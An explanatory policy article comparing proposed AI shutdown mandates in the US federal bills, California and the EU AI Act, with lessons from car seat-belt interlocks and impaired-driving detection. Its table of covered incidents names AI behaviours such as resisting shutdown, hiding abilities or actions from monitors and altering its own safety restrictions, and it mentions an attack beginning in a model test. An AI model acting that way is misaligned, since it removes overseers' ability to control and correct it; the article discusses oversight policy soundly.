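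| Covered incident | What the bill includes |
|---|---|
| Resisting shutdown | The AI sabotages or interferes with a lawful instruction to shut it down |
| Serious harm | Conduct that the developer or operator did not intend causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in economic damage |
| Concealment | The AI hides an ability, intention or action from a monitor or shutdown mechanism |
| Loss of control | The AI pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend, for example by changing its own safety restrictions |

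If the Secretary found that such an incident had occurred, they could order a proportionate response. The company would have to comply "as soon as practicable", preserve the model and its records, and confirm that it had carried out the order. As far as practicable, it would also have to tell operators and users about the order and how it might affect them. Officials would then check the result. The bill doesn't guarantee that customers would be told before a stop, so a hospital might learn of the order only when its software fails.

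An appeal would not suspend the order. The company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary to reconsider, and the Secretary would have five days to answer. If the Secretary didn't answer, the request would count as refused. The company's customers could therefore be without service for seven days before it got a first answer. The company could also go to the federal appeals court in Washington within 60 days. The bill gives an operator that loses the system no such appeal, even though the operator may know most about the harm the order is causing.

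Fines could reach $2 million a day for most violations and $20 million a day for violating the emergency provisions, but there is no penalty for shutting down more than an order requires. A company unsure of an order's scope would therefore have good reason to shut out more customers than it had to, much as Anthropic did with Fable 5 in June.

The bill takes some account of operators. When writing the rules, the Secretary would have to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure and a graduated set of measures, from throttling a system to moving dependent work onto a backup or an earlier version. But the bill would not oblige the Secretary to require any of these measures. The section on emergency orders does not repeat the instruction about infrastructure, relying instead on the general requirement that the response be proportionate.

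The introduced text also sets no numerical reliability target, no limit on missed or false stops, and no deadline in minutes or hours for carrying out an order. The Secretary could add such figures by rule and would have to publish voluntary shutdown standards within 180 days.

Under another clause, a technical defect is not a violation if the company corrects it within 30 days of discovering it. That encourages companies to admit faults, but a company whose switch failed in an emergency might avoid a fine by repairing it three weeks later. In a related criticism, Colgan and colleagues argue that current proposals generally concentrate on who should decide to stop a system and neglect how to carry out the decision.

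The bill also might not have covered the incident that made it topical, the attack on Hugging Face. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) points out that the bill does not cover incidents that occur in structured testing, and the attack began in a test of a model that OpenAI had not released. Supporters could argue that an attack on another company's servers is no longer part of the test, but the bill's wording leaves this unclear.

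On 26 November the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee. Lieu wants Congress to pass it before the current session ends on 3 January, after which he would have to introduce it again. The bill may have a better chance in the next session, since Democrats won both chambers in November and Lieu will hold the party's fourth-ranking House post.

### Kennedy's button and Paul's objection

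Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, has proposed the AI Emergency Button Act, which would require anyone selling an advanced AI model in the United States to build in a way of shutting it down, but would let the company decide when to use it. In September 2026 he asked the Senate to advance the bill by unanimous consent, a shortcut that a single senator can block, and Senator Rand Paul of Kentucky blocked it.

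Paul thought Congress should understand the technology better before imposing a broad requirement. According to the Turkish news site Anews, he asked, "Are doctors going to have to build a kill switch into drug prescription analysis?" He suggested a bipartisan committee to study the risks, but Kennedy rejected the idea as another delay.

As Kennedy described it, the duty would fall on companies that sell advanced models, so doctors would not have to build anything. But Paul had reason to worry about medical software. If a developer shut down the model behind a hospital's prescription checker, the checker would stop too, and a dangerous combination of drugs might get through. The remedy is a backup, such as an older rule-based checker or a pharmacist. Kennedy's public explanation did not cover who would provide it.

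Leaving the decision to the company removes the risk that a government will order a stop for political reasons. But the company loses revenue when it stops a popular model, and its staff may misjudge the danger, as OpenAI's did when they let a test continue in June. A customer that distrusts Washington might prefer Kennedy's bill, while people who live near a power station that uses the model might prefer Lieu's.

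### California's proposed emergency power

In 2024, Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have required developers of the most powerful models to be able to shut them down fully. In September 2026 he returned to the idea with an executive order that gave officials and outside experts until 16 November to recommend changes to the law. The order did not require a switch, as CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* noted.

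Their recommendations included shutdown procedures verified by someone other than the developer. According to the press release *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (Governor of California, 2026), the state would set minimum safety standards, and licensed outside organisations would test models against them throughout development and use. This is potentially more useful to an operator than a bare duty to have a switch, because a verifier could measure how often the switch fails. The press release does not specify whether verifiers would also have to count false stops.

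The state could also order an immediate shutdown, according to UA.News' *California proposes emergency shutdowns of dangerous AI models*, but only if officials had compelling evidence of an imminent catastrophe or a serious risk that people would lose control of the model. They would have to choose the least restrictive measure that removed the threat and lift the order once the danger had passed. Afterwards, the state's emergency office would investigate and update its guidance.

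California's officials could act before any disaster, whereas the federal bill requires a covered incident first. An earlier stop can prevent more harm, but it rests on a prediction, so more of the orders are likely to be false stops. The developer could ask a court to suspend the order while it reviewed the case, which is better for an operator than having to wait for the official who issued the order to reconsider it.

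The governor's power is meant as a last resort. It would apply when a developer cannot or will not contain a dangerous system, according to Saxena in *California Governor Seeks Action on AI Safety Bills Within 30 Days*. The report calls for several layers of intervention rather than a simple on-off switch, according to Newsweek's *Gavin Newsom wants California to have power to shut down "rogue" AI* (2026). Companies would also have to report most serious incidents within 48 hours instead of 15 days, and imminent catastrophic risks within 24 hours.

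None of this was law at the beginning of December. Newsom said on 23 November that his administration had drafted legislation and wanted it passed within 30 days, before he leaves office, but legislators could not introduce new bills until 7 December. Congress might also limit what California can do through the FRONTIER Act, another House bill, which would stop states from imposing certain new duties on AI developers. One of its sponsors has since outlined a version that would keep stricter state laws.

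*Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI blog post for risk managers, raises two questions about all these plans: has anyone tested the shutdown procedure, and does anyone know what evidence would trigger it? An operator can ask its supplier both questions now, without waiting for a law.

### Europe's stop button

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires developers of high-risk systems to provide a stop button and to let overseers ignore or reverse the system's output. The Act has passed, but operators cannot rely on the stop requirement yet. High-risk systems include safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, along with many medical devices. The Act does not apply to systems used only for military purposes.

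This switch belongs to the operator, so it attracts much less suspicion than a government order. The Act also requires operators to assign oversight to people with the right training and authority, and to suspend a system if they have reason to think it poses a serious risk. Developers must state how accurate the system is, but the Act sets no maximum rate of missed or false stops.

The EU postponed these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as those in power supply, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The technical standards for complying were not ready. The delay gives suppliers time to build better switches, but a European hospital that wants a better switch before the duties apply has to ask for it in the contract.

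| Measure | Who decides to stop the system | Position at the start of December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act (H.R. 9917) | The Secretary of Homeland Security, through an order to the company | In committee |
| AI Emergency Button Act | The company that sells the model | Fast-track attempt blocked in September |
| California's recommendations | State officials, if the developer cannot or will not act | Draft legislation, not yet passed |
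| EU AI Act, Article 14 | The operator's own staff | Law, with duties postponed to 2027 and 2028 |

### The car that would not start

Americans quickly turned against a compulsory gate in the 1970s, when the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) required most 1974 model cars to have a starter interlock. Sensors detected whether each front seat was occupied, and the engine would not start until everyone in those seats had sat down and then fastened a seat belt.

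By the regulator's standard, a car that would not start for a driver who refused to wear a belt was working correctly. But a heavy shopping bag or a dog on the passenger seat could register as an unbelted passenger, and a faulty sensor could strand a driver who had done everything right. An override under the bonnet allowed one start, but the driver had to get out of the car to use it, even in the rain.

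The interlock did increase belt use. Leon Robertson of the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety observed drivers in several American cities and reported in 1975 that 59% wore belts in cars with the interlock, compared with 28% in 1973 models that had only a buzzer and a light. Many of the other 41% in interlock cars had presumably disconnected the device or left the belt permanently fastened behind them.

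In October 1974, about a year after the first cars with mandatory seat-belt interlocks went on sale, Congress barred NHTSA from requiring devices that keep a car from starting until belts are fastened. It also barred the agency from requiring a warning buzzer that sounded for more than eight seconds. The buzzer limit lasted until 2012, so the backlash against the interlock also kept NHTSA from requiring longer warnings, a milder measure, for 38 years. State laws that fine unbelted drivers but don't prevent their cars from starting helped raise belt use to 91.9% in 2023.

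New Jersey's smart-gun law provoked resistance even before the required product was on sale. The seat-belt interlock is a clearer warning because drivers had used it. It saved lives on average, but it annoyed millions of people who couldn't point to a crash it had prevented. Supporters of AI mandates could make the same mistake by requiring a crude shutdown switch before anyone has measured its errors.

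### Cars that detect impaired drivers

In 2021, Congress ordered NHTSA to write a similar rule about impaired driving. New cars would have to detect when a driver may be impaired or is over the legal blood alcohol limit, without the driver doing anything, and then prevent or limit driving. NHTSA counted 12,429 deaths in crashes involving an alcohol-impaired driver in 2023. The law cites an estimate that the technology could prevent more than 9,400 deaths a year.

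The agency asked for public comments in January 2024 and missed the November 2024 deadline for a final rule. False rejections are one of its main problems, because almost all trips are sober. If 200 million drivers each made 1,000 sober trips a year and the system wrongly blocked 0.1% of them, the average driver would face one false rejection a year. That would total 200 million nationwide, or about 21,000 for each life saved.

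If every false rejection wasted $20 of someone's time, the cost would be about $425,000 per life saved, far below the more than $13 million at which the US Department of Transportation values preventing a death. But some blocked drivers would be fleeing a wildfire or taking a child to hospital. If more than one false rejection in 21,000 led to a death, the technology would cause more deaths than it prevented. The false rejection rate in emergencies therefore matters far more than the average rate, and whether the rule is worth having could depend on an override that lets a driver start the car and explain later.

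Opponents in Congress call the technology a kill switch, and they have tried to cut off funding for the mandate before any ordinary driver has used the device. The House rejected Representative Thomas Massie's attempt by 229 votes to 201 in November 2023, and another attempt failed in January 2026.

All 50 states have laws that can require people convicted of drunk driving to blow into a breath-testing interlock before their car will start. These devices can give false readings, but some convicted drivers accept them because their only alternative is often not to drive at all. A driver with no conviction gets no comparable benefit in return for the risk that her car won't start.
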